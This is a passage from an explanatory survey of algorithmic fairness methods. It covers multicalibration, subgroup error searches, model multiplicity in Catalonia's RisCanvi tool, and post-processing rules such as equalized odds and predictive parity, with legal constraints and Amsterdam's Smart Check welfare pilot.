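Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that multicalibration, unlike many other fairness requirements, reduces accuracy very little, if at all. This is true compared with leaving a model uncorrected, but the records used to correct the model could have helped train it instead.

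Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this trade-off in about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets of tables, images and text. They used ten kinds of model, from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Models trained without the extra step were also trained on the records otherwise held back for corrections. Models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be fairly well calibrated in the subgroups, so the extra step was most useful for kinds of model that are usually poorly calibrated. Ordinary recalibration, which ignores subgroups, was sometimes enough.

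This fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that training a model to reduce its errors tends to calibrate it within groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory to large collections of groups. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some benchmarks, fitting a single rising curve to the scores gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for explicit corrections. It suggests that one difficulty is that the algorithms have to round predictions to a limited set of values at every step.

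An auditor should therefore test many subgroups before asking for corrections. A good result covers only the groups tested. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that multicalibration's guarantee means little if the features can't identify a community's qualified members or the data include too few of them. Multicalibration also takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it can closely reproduce label bias.

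Multicalibration does not equalize error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that an accurate model for predicting Tay-Sachs disease may produce more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews, who have the disease more often, as long as the model also distinguishes between people within each population.

### How far multicalibration answers Hu

To prove that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, Hu considers the people about whom an imperfect algorithm was wrong, a group that nobody could have identified in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives a city an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days. It rains on eight of them. The forecast was badly wrong about the two sunny days, but no information available a year earlier could have identified them. Likewise, a score equal to each person's true risk would be calibrated,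 apart from chance, for every group that an official could define from the recorded features.

This answers the objection that the standard is impossible to meet, but it doesn't solve the reference class problem, because recording a new feature could still give Emily a different true risk. Someone also has to choose the groups. Hu accepts that multicalibration may make individual predictions more likely to be correct, but denies that it makes the same score mean the same thing for everyone. Multicalibration can support the narrower claim that an official who learns that a person belongs to one of the listed groups has little reason to change the estimate. That is useful to a court, but it doesn't establish that two people with the same score are equally dangerous.

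### Searching for badly predicted subgroups

A search can also start without a list of groups. The unfairness tree, a method Neher and Wolfson published in August 2026, searches for groups of patients whose outcomes were worse or better than a medical risk score predicted, and describes each group by a few characteristics.

For each characteristic, such as age, the method puts patients in order and compares two running totals. One is the share of all outcomes that occurred up to a given age, and the other is the share of all predicted risk up to that age. Let $Z_{ij}$ be the value of characteristic $j$ for patient $i$, $R_i$ the patient's score, and $\hat Y_i^0$ the estimated outcome without treatment. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

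$$T_j=\max_z\left|\frac{\sum_{i:\,Z_{ij}\le z}\hat Y_i^0}{\sum_i \hat Y_i^0}-\frac{\sum_{i:\,Z_{ij}\le z}R_i}{\sum_i R_i}\right|.$$

If patients under 60 account for 30 percent of the deaths but only 20 percent of the predicted deaths, the gap at that age is 0.10. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the method shuffles the pairs of outcomes and scores among patients 500 times and recalculates the gap each time. It then divides the patients by the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap, at the point where the gap is largest. It repeats the search within each group and stops when no gap is statistically significant or after five levels of division.

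Because the test compares shares, it would not detect a model that doubled everyone's predicted risk. It also averages over all scores within a subgroup, so overestimates at some scores can cancel out underestimates at others. An auditor therefore still needs an ordinary calibration curve.

In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences in performance, the method wrongly found a subgroup 4.8 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent. When the simulations included a large error for some groups, it found a difference 94 percent of the time. It identified the characteristics behind a large error 92 percent of the time, but those behind a small error only 6 percent. It was generally worse at finding the right combination of characteristics than at finding each one separately.

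Neher and Wolfson then used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in the early 1990s, on 30,510 patients who had received one of two clot-dissolving drugs. They fitted six models of death within 30 days to a fifth of the data, searched three fifths for subgroups, and kept the last fifth to check the results. All six models had similar discriminative ability, about 0.78 to 0.82, and were generally well calibrated overall.

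The search nevertheless found large subgroups with poor predictions. One of the more detailed models underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited a long time for relief and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated the risk of 5,993 American patients with less severe signs of heart failure and heart damage in certain locations. An audit by race and sex would probably have missed both groups. Most of the subgroups were defined by at least three characteristics, and the simplest models tended to have the largest errors.

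Many of these patterns reappeared in the last fifth of the data, especially for subgroups of at least 50 patients. The size of each error is less certain, because searching for the largest gaps tends to exaggerate them. Neher and Wolfson treat the estimates as exploratory and don't regard a difference in performance as proof of unfairness.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Even a thorough search of one model's errors doesn't show whether an equally good model would have given the same person a different score. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies this problem using RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The data cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Singh and Castillo counted people as reoffending if they committed a new crime within five years and returned to prison to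 serve a sentence for it, which avoids using arrests as the outcome.

The researchers trained simple models that add up points for 43 features, such as age at first offence and level of education. They kept 78 whose training error was within about one percentage point of the best they had found, and whose error rates differed little between age, sex and nationality groups. They then compared the models' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019.

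Two models chosen at random agreed about a person 91 percent of the time. All 78 models agreed for about 70 percent of people. The other 30 percent received conflicting predictions, so whether the tool flagged them could depend on which model the prison service chose. Most of these people were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo regard this disagreement as limited. They proved a lower bound on how often equally accurate models must agree. If each of 78 models were wrong about 30 percent of people, and the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible, two models would agree only 57 percent of the time. The real models agreed much more often because they tended to misjudge the same people, even though they weighted the features very differently.

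When the models disagree about a person, that person's classification depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Agreement is less informative, because it does not prove that a prediction is right for the individual. All 78 models used the same features, so they could all classify two people the same way even if their risks differed because of an unrecorded factor.

Singh and Castillo suggest resolving that doubt in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest of the 78 scores. The system then flags a person only if every model would. On the people released in 2019, the results were:

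| | Current RisCanvi | Single points-based model, average of ten | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates between groups | 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates between groups | 15.0 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

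RisCanvi's accuracy looks good only because it flags very few people and because 71 percent of those released did not reoffend. Compared with a single new model, the lowest-score rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people in this sample and miss about 75 more who reoffended.

Part of the improvement probably comes from correcting a general tendency to flag too many people. About 55 percent of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29 percent of those released in 2019. The training data were unbalanced because, for releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could include only people who had already reoffended, since the others had not yet completed five years without a new sentence. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this imbalance helps explain why the rule worked. A higher threshold on a single model might have achieved some of the same gain.

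Each person's lowest score would understate risk on average even if all 78 scores were calibrated probabilities, so a developer would have to recalibrate it before officials could read it as a probability. Singh and Castillo defend using the lowest score only for punitive decisions. In a health programme, it would deny care to the patients the models disagreed about.

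## Methods for turning scores into decisions, and what they cost

Singh and Castillo's lowest-score rule wrongly flags fewer prisoners but misses more people who go on to reoffend. Any rule for acting on scores involves a similar trade-off. Developers often set the rule through post-processing, which leaves the trained model unchanged and changes only how scores lead to decisions. They need past outcomes to set the rule, but applying it requires only each person's score and, usually, their group. An institution can therefore use post-processing on a commercial score without seeing the formula.

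### One threshold for everyone

The simplest rule flags everyone whose score reaches a single threshold. If the scores equal people's true risks and a given mistake does the same harm in every group, no other rule does less total harm, which follows from Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument about bail. With a threshold of 0.5, the running example produces 240 mistakes among 1,200 people. If a flag means jail, the rule most harms people in Group 1 without the outcome, who receive 60 of the 80 wrong flags. If a flag means help, the rule most harms people in Group 2 with the outcome, because it misses 100 of those 180 people.

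Applying the same score cutoff to everyone may not hold everyone to the same level of risk. Hardt and colleagues studied this using credit scores from 2003 for 301,536 Americans in four racial groups. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, about 18 percent of people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt within the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers considered a lender who profits from borrowers whose risk of default is below that rate. Because the same score implied different default rates for different races, the lender would profit most by setting a separate cutoff for each race.

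| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same default risk at the cutoff for every race | 100% |
| Same score cutoff for every race | 99.3% |
| Same approval rate among people who would not default (equal opportunity) | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Same approval rate among all applicants (demographic parity) | 69.8% |

The shared cutoff cost the lender almost nothing. But among people who would not have defaulted, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants.

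### Matching both error rates

To satisfy equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues start with each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the system flags nobody, to (1, 1), where it flags everybody. In the running example, flagging everyone who scores 0.8 puts Group 1 at (0.20, 0.80) and Group 2 at (0.048, 0.444).

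The developer can reach the points between thresholds by flagging some people at random. For example, flagging a random half of the people in Group 1 who score 0.8 gives (0.10, 0.40), halfway between (0, 0) and (0.20, 0.80). With more randomness, the developer can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, the line on which decisions are no better than chance. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the developer must choose from the region under both curves. The best choice is on the region's upper edge, and its position there depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

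Let $f$ be the false positive rate. Near the point where the curves cross, the true positive rate is $4f$ for Group 1 and $0.417+0.583f$ for Group 2. The two are equal when $f$ is 0.122, which gives a true positive rate of 0.488. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this is the best point that the groups can share. Reaching it means flagging only 61 percent of the people in Group 1 who score 0.8, and, in Group 2, everyone who scores 0.8 and about 39 people who score 0.2.

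| | Group 1, one threshold | Group 2, one threshold | Group 1, equalized odds | Group 2, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 300 | 100 | 183 | 139 |
| Flagged without the outcome | 60 | 20 | 37 | 51 |
| Missed with the outcome | 60 | 100 | 154 | 92 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 4.8% | 12% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 56% | 51% | 51% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

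The decisions now satisfy equalized odds, but they fail predictive parity and the number of mistakes rises from 240 to 334. If a flag means jail, 117 people in Group 1 with a risk of 0.8 avoid it by chance, while 39 people in Group 2 with a risk of 0.2 go to jail. Fewer harmless people are flagged in Group 1, but more are flagged in Group 2.

A score with many values may not need a lottery, because if two groups' curves cross, a fixed threshold for each group can reach the crossing point. Small and colleagues point out that three or more curves are very unlikely to cross at the same point, and two curves may not cross at all. In those cases, Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds for a group. A lender would approve everyone above the upper threshold, refuse everyone below the lower one, and draw lots for applicants in between.

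When one group's curve lies below all the others, the system has to predict as poorly for everyone as it does for that group. This explains most of the lost profit in the credit data. The lender also became more cautious, so people of every race who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is close to the best possible, the adjusted decisions are close to the best that satisfy equalized odds. But they recommend the adjustment only when it is no longer possible to collect better features and more data.

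Equal opportunity adds fewer mistakes than equalized odds because it constrains only one error rate. In the running example, the corresponding rule equalizes only false positive rates, and its most accurate version makes 288 mistakes. It leaves decisions about Group 1 unchanged and raises Group 2's false positive rate to 20 percent by flagging 80 people who score 0.2. This would be absurd in a bail court, because it would send 64 more harmless people to jail without making anyone in Group 1 safer from a wrong flag.

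### Keeping calibration and matching one error rate

The method in *On Fairness and Calibration* keeps the scores calibrated and equalizes one kind of error between groups. It measures errors in the scores themselves. The false positive error, $c_{FP}$, is the average score of people without the outcome, and the false negative error, $c_{FN}$, is one minus the average score of people with it. For a calibrated score in a group with base rate $p$,

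$$c_{FN}=\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{FP}.$$

Both errors therefore rise and fall together within a group, but their ratio depends on the group's base rate. So when base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score can match only one of the two errors across groups.

To match one error, the developer makes the score less informative for the group that has less of it. A random share $\alpha$ of that group's members receive the group's base rate as their score. The scores remain calibrated because the people chosen at random have the outcome about as often as the whole group. If $g_1$ is the larger error, $g_2$ the smaller one, and $g_2^0$ the error that would result from giving everyone in the second group its base rate, the share is

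$$\alpha=\frac{g_1-g_2}{g_2^0-g_2}.$$

Suppose the running example had more accurate scores of 0.9 and 0.1, still calibrated in each group. The false positive error would be 0.18 in Group 1 and 0.13 in Group 2, and giving everyone in Group 2 a score of 0.3 would raise its error to 0.30. The formula gives a share of 30 percent, so 180 people in Group 2 would have their scores replaced with 0.3. This would match the groups' false positive errors, but it would also raise Group 2's false negative error from 0.30 to 0.42. Both of Group 1's errors would stay at 0.18, so the gap in false negative errors would double from 0.12 to 0.24.

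With the original scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the method cannot match either type of error across the two groups. Group 1's false positive error is 0.32, but even giving everyone in Group 2 that group's base rate as their score raises its error only to 0.30. Group 2's false negative error is 0.53, and a calibrated score cannot raise Group 1's above 0.50.

In one of three experiments, the researchers predicted income. They could equalize false negative errors for women and men, but this widened the gap in false positive errors. In data on heart disease among 906 adults, they combined the two kinds of error, counting a missed diagnosis three times as heavily as a false alarm. Middle-aged and older adults already had similar totals, so the method changed little. The researchers met the same obstacle as before only with COMPAS, where they could not equalize false positive errors by race because white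 defendants would have needed scores less informative than their group's base rate.

"On Fairness and Calibration" raises two objections to its own method. The method makes the score worse for one group without improving it for the other, and it requires officials to ignore information about people chosen at random. A different method might spread the burden more evenly, but it could not produce fewer errors while meeting both requirements. The paper therefore suggests that institutions choose either calibration or equal error rates, and look for better data on the group with the larger errors.

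### Matching the predictive values

An institution that chooses calibration may still fail predictive parity, because a threshold groups together people with different scores. Suppose two new groups, L and M, have these calibrated scores:

| Score | People in Group L | People in Group M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 300 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags 300 people in each group. Of those flagged, 80 percent in Group L and 70 percent in Group M have the outcome. The running example avoids this difference only because everyone flagged in it has the same score.

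Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, worked out the most accurate way to restore predictive parity when a score has a limited number of values. For one group with base rate $\pi$, let $\mu$ be the share of people flagged, $p$ the positive predictive value, and $q$ the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. These quantities must satisfy

$$\pi=\mu p+(1-\mu)q.$$

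For a given $\mu$, flagging people from the highest score downwards gives the largest possible $p$ and the smallest possible $q$. Flagging the same number at random makes both equal to the base rate. Mixing the two rules produces every pair on the line between these two points. The lines for all values of $\mu$ form the group's feasible region, which contains every pair of predictive values achievable with the score.

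Predictive parity requires the same pair in every group, so the developer must choose a point where the groups' regions overlap. The most accurate rule lies on the edge of that overlap. The edge is made up of a limited number of simple curves, so the algorithm can search all of it, solving a quadratic equation on each curve to find the point with the lowest loss. Usually, one group can use a threshold at that point, possibly with a lottery at a single score. The same point lies inside the other group's region, so that group's decisions need additional randomness.

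For Groups L and M, the best solution is to flag 50 randomly chosen people in Group L who score 0.1. Then 70 percent of flagged people and 10 percent of unflagged people have the outcome in both groups. The total number of mistakes rises from 210 to 250. Group M's decisions do not change, so all the new mistakes are in Group L, where 45 more people without the outcome are flagged.

Benger and Ligett tested the algorithm on credit scores. Under the most accurate rule, 91 percent of approved white applicants and 79 percent of approved Black applicants repaid. Among refused applicants, 20 percent of white applicants and 13 percent of Black applicants would have repaid. Under predictive parity, the repayment rates in both groups were 91 percent for approved applicants and 23 percent for refused applicants, and accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.8 percent. The lender had to approve fewer Black applicants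 to raise their repayment rate, and refused more who would have repaid. Satisfying this test could therefore reduce lending to the group that already had less access to credit.

In the COMPAS data, the most accurate rule with predictive parity flagged Black defendants who scored 5 or more. The rule for white defendants required a lottery, but the closest simple threshold was 6, which is more lenient. Under a shared threshold, flagged Black defendants have higher average scores than flagged white defendants, and so a higher positive predictive value. Predictive parity therefore requires a higher threshold for white defendants.

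Enforcing predictive parity can also reduce accuracy very little. In Californian census data on income, accuracy fell from 81.90 to 81.67 percent, and the remaining gaps between men and women in the two predictive values averaged less than half a percentage point. But a solution that makes real distinctions within every group exists only if all the groups' regions overlap, which becomes less likely as the number of groups grows. When several solutions exist, the algorithm can choose the one closest to equalized odds instead of the most accurate one. Benger and Ligett found that this choice was often nearly as accurate.

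### Leaving some cases to someone else

A system can also abstain and pass a case to another decision-maker. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) showed in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that a system that abstains can equalize both predictive values and both error rates across groups, among the people it does decide about.

Their method abstains on some people so that those remaining in each group have the same mix of scores. In the running example, the system could abstain on 200 people in Group 1 who score 0.8 and 200 people in Group 2 who score 0.2. Each group would then have 100 people who score 0.8 and 300 who score 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would give both groups a positive predictive value of 80 percent, a false positive rate of 8 percent and a false negative rate of 43 percent.

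Abstaining doesn't remove the conflict, because somebody still has to decide about the other 400 people, who are all high-risk in Group 1 and all low-risk in Group 2. Once every case has been decided, the impossibility theorems apply to the decisions as a whole. Abstaining helps most if the second decision-maker has better information, such as a more accurate medical test.

In the COMPAS data, Canetti and colleagues could match all four rates by abstaining in about 25 percent of cases. If they abstained only for Black defendants, the figure was about 36 percent. Many of these defendants had very high or very low scores, where the tool was relatively confident. A simpler method uses two thresholds per group and abstains only on scores between them. It approximately matched the two predictive values while abstaining in fewer than 20 percent of cases, but the resulting rule was much stricter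 for Black defendants than for white defendants.

Waiting for a second decision can harm people. A defendant may stay in jail until another hearing, and a delayed loan may hurt a poor applicant more than a rich one. An auditor must also decide how to count deferred cases. Leaving them out of the error rates ignores what happens to those people, but counting them as correct makes sense only if the second decision is very accurate.

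### Mixing the criteria

Some institutions may prefer to satisfy each criterion partly. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets officials assign weights to calibration, balance among people without the outcome, and balance among people with it.

The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It first builds three sets of scores for each group. The first set is recalibrated. In the second, people without the outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. The third does the same for people with the outcome.

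It then looks for the distribution $\mu$ that minimizes

$$\theta_A W^2(\mu,\mu_A)+\theta_B W^2(\mu,\mu_B)+\theta_C W^2(\mu,\mu_C),$$

where $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ are the three distributions and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. The distance $W$ is the root mean square of how far scores have to move. The solution amounts to averaging the three sets of scores rank by rank. If the middle score in a group is 0.3 in the first set, 0.5 in the second and 0.4 in the third, equal weights give 0.4. The result is a conversion table for each group, which officials can apply to new people whose outcomes they don't yet know.

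Zehlike and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated loan applicants, using a score that overrated one group and underrated the other. The positive outcome was being creditworthy.

| | Original score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 88% |
| Uncreditworthy applicants approved, advantaged group | 87% | 56% |
| Uncreditworthy applicants approved, disadvantaged group | 0% | 6% |
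| Creditworthy applicants refused, advantaged group | 0.2% | 3% |
| Creditworthy applicants refused, disadvantaged group | 99% | 45% |

Creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group gained most, although almost half of them still could not get a loan. Accuracy rose because the original score was so badly biased, so a developer who started with accurate scores could not expect the same gain. A compromise satisfies none of the three criteria fully. Zehlike and colleagues could not rule out a mixture that made all three worse, though none of their experiments produced one.

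For COMPAS, the method reclassified only people close to the threshold. Zehlike and colleagues concluded that the tool predicted too poorly to be worth correcting and recommended abandoning it. They had more success with product rankings from the online fashion shop Zalando, where every version helped relevant products from less visible brands.

### When places are limited

The rules so far can flag different numbers of people. But a hospital with 300 places in a programme has to fill exactly 300, so giving a place to one patient takes it from another. Petersen and colleagues suggest that each group's share of the places should match its share of the people with the outcome. This can hold for any number of places only if the distributions of high scores have the same shape in each group, and with accurate scores they often don't.

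They measure the shortfall by dividing a group's share of the places by its share of the people with the outcome. They count any ratio above 1 as 1, then average the ratios over all thresholds. In the earlier example, Group K had 40 percent of the people with the outcome but got 33 percent of the places at a threshold of 0.8, so its ratio at that threshold is 0.83.

The shortfall can be much larger if a score predicts better for one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) show in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that that group may take nearly all the places, even if both groups have the same base rate. Equal opportunity can then overcorrect. It requires the programme to reach the same share of people in need in each group, so the group with less informative scores must receive more places to make up for those that go to people who are not in need.

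Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease, and a clinic can examine 100 people. In the first group, 100 people can be identified from their scores as each having a 90 percent chance of disease, while everyone in the second group scores 1 percent.

| Rule | Places for the first group | Places for the second group | Expected cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 100 | 0 | 90 |
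| Equal opportunity | 1 | 99 | 2 |
| Equal number of places | 50 | 50 | 45.5 |

Requiring equal opportunity makes the programme almost useless for both groups. The loss grows as the second group's scores become less informative, and it has no fixed limit.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two alternatives that limit the loss in cases found. The first adapts proportional fairness, an idea from research on dividing resources. For two equal groups, it maximizes the product of the numbers of cases found in each. With calibrated scores, it finds at least half as many cases as the most efficient rule. The second modifies equal opportunity by comparing the cases found in each group with the number the clinic could find if it gave that group all the places, rather than with everyone in the group who has the disease. With $m$ groups, it finds at least $1/m$ as many cases as the most efficient rule.

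In the clinic example, both alternatives divide the places equally. They find many more cases than equal opportunity does, but only about half as many as the most efficient rule. Almost everyone in the second group who has the disease goes undiagnosed under every rule in the table, and only better information about that group would change this.

### Group-specific rules and the law

Most of these methods treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which can be illegal. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore could not use Hardt and colleagues' method to equalize error rates by race on a hiring test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race or sex in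 lending, so separate cutoffs for Black and white borrowers would be very hard to defend.

If a court or public agency set thresholds by race, the policy would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The Supreme Court applied that test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) when it rejected race-conscious university admissions. Rules that depend on sex face a somewhat less demanding test.

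In the European Union, treating someone less favourably because of race or sex is generally direct discrimination in the areas the equality directives cover, such as employment. The law allows some positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistical differences in risk.

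The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. This does not by itself make it lawful to use different thresholds for different groups. Zehlike and colleagues note that discrimination law generally doesn't favour one fairness measure over another, and that courts often balance conflicting rights. The researchers see a weighted compromise as a way to do this balancing, but a separate conversion table for each group could face the same objection as a separate threshold.

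A developer can reduce the legal risk by using group membership only during training, as Hester and colleagues did in their proposed model for federal prisons.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from a model before using it on real welfare applicants. The project began in 2021 and produced Smart Check, which selected applications for further investigation. According to its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the city trained the model on historical data and gave it 15 pieces of information about each application. An enforcement department employee then checked the applications it selected. The city also tested the model for bias related to characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

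The technology speaker Mark writes in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the first version of the city's welfare model unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that the city's corrections included reweighting the data. Reweighting gives some past cases more influence during training, so it changes the model itself, unlike post-processing.

The city then tried the revised model on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, the model still showed some biases, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. If the first version was biased against men, the bias by sex had reversed.

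Guo and Geiger (2025) worked with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* to reconstruct the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an article for MIT Technology Review. The city had released several versions of the model, and data on how it assessed real applicants, in response to a public records request. Few governments give outsiders this much material to check a failed system.

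A correction that works on past data can fail on new applicants even if the model stays the same. Suppose officials used the equalized-odds rule from the running example, but 60 new people in Group 2 without the outcome scored 0.8, compared with 20 in the example. That group's false positive rate would rise from 12 to 21 percent, while Group 1's would stay at 12 percent. An institution therefore has to repeat the audit after deployment, as Amsterdam did in its pilot.

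The city also found that Smart Check was not effective. Equal error rates across groups would not have solved that problem, because an investigation burdens an applicant either way.
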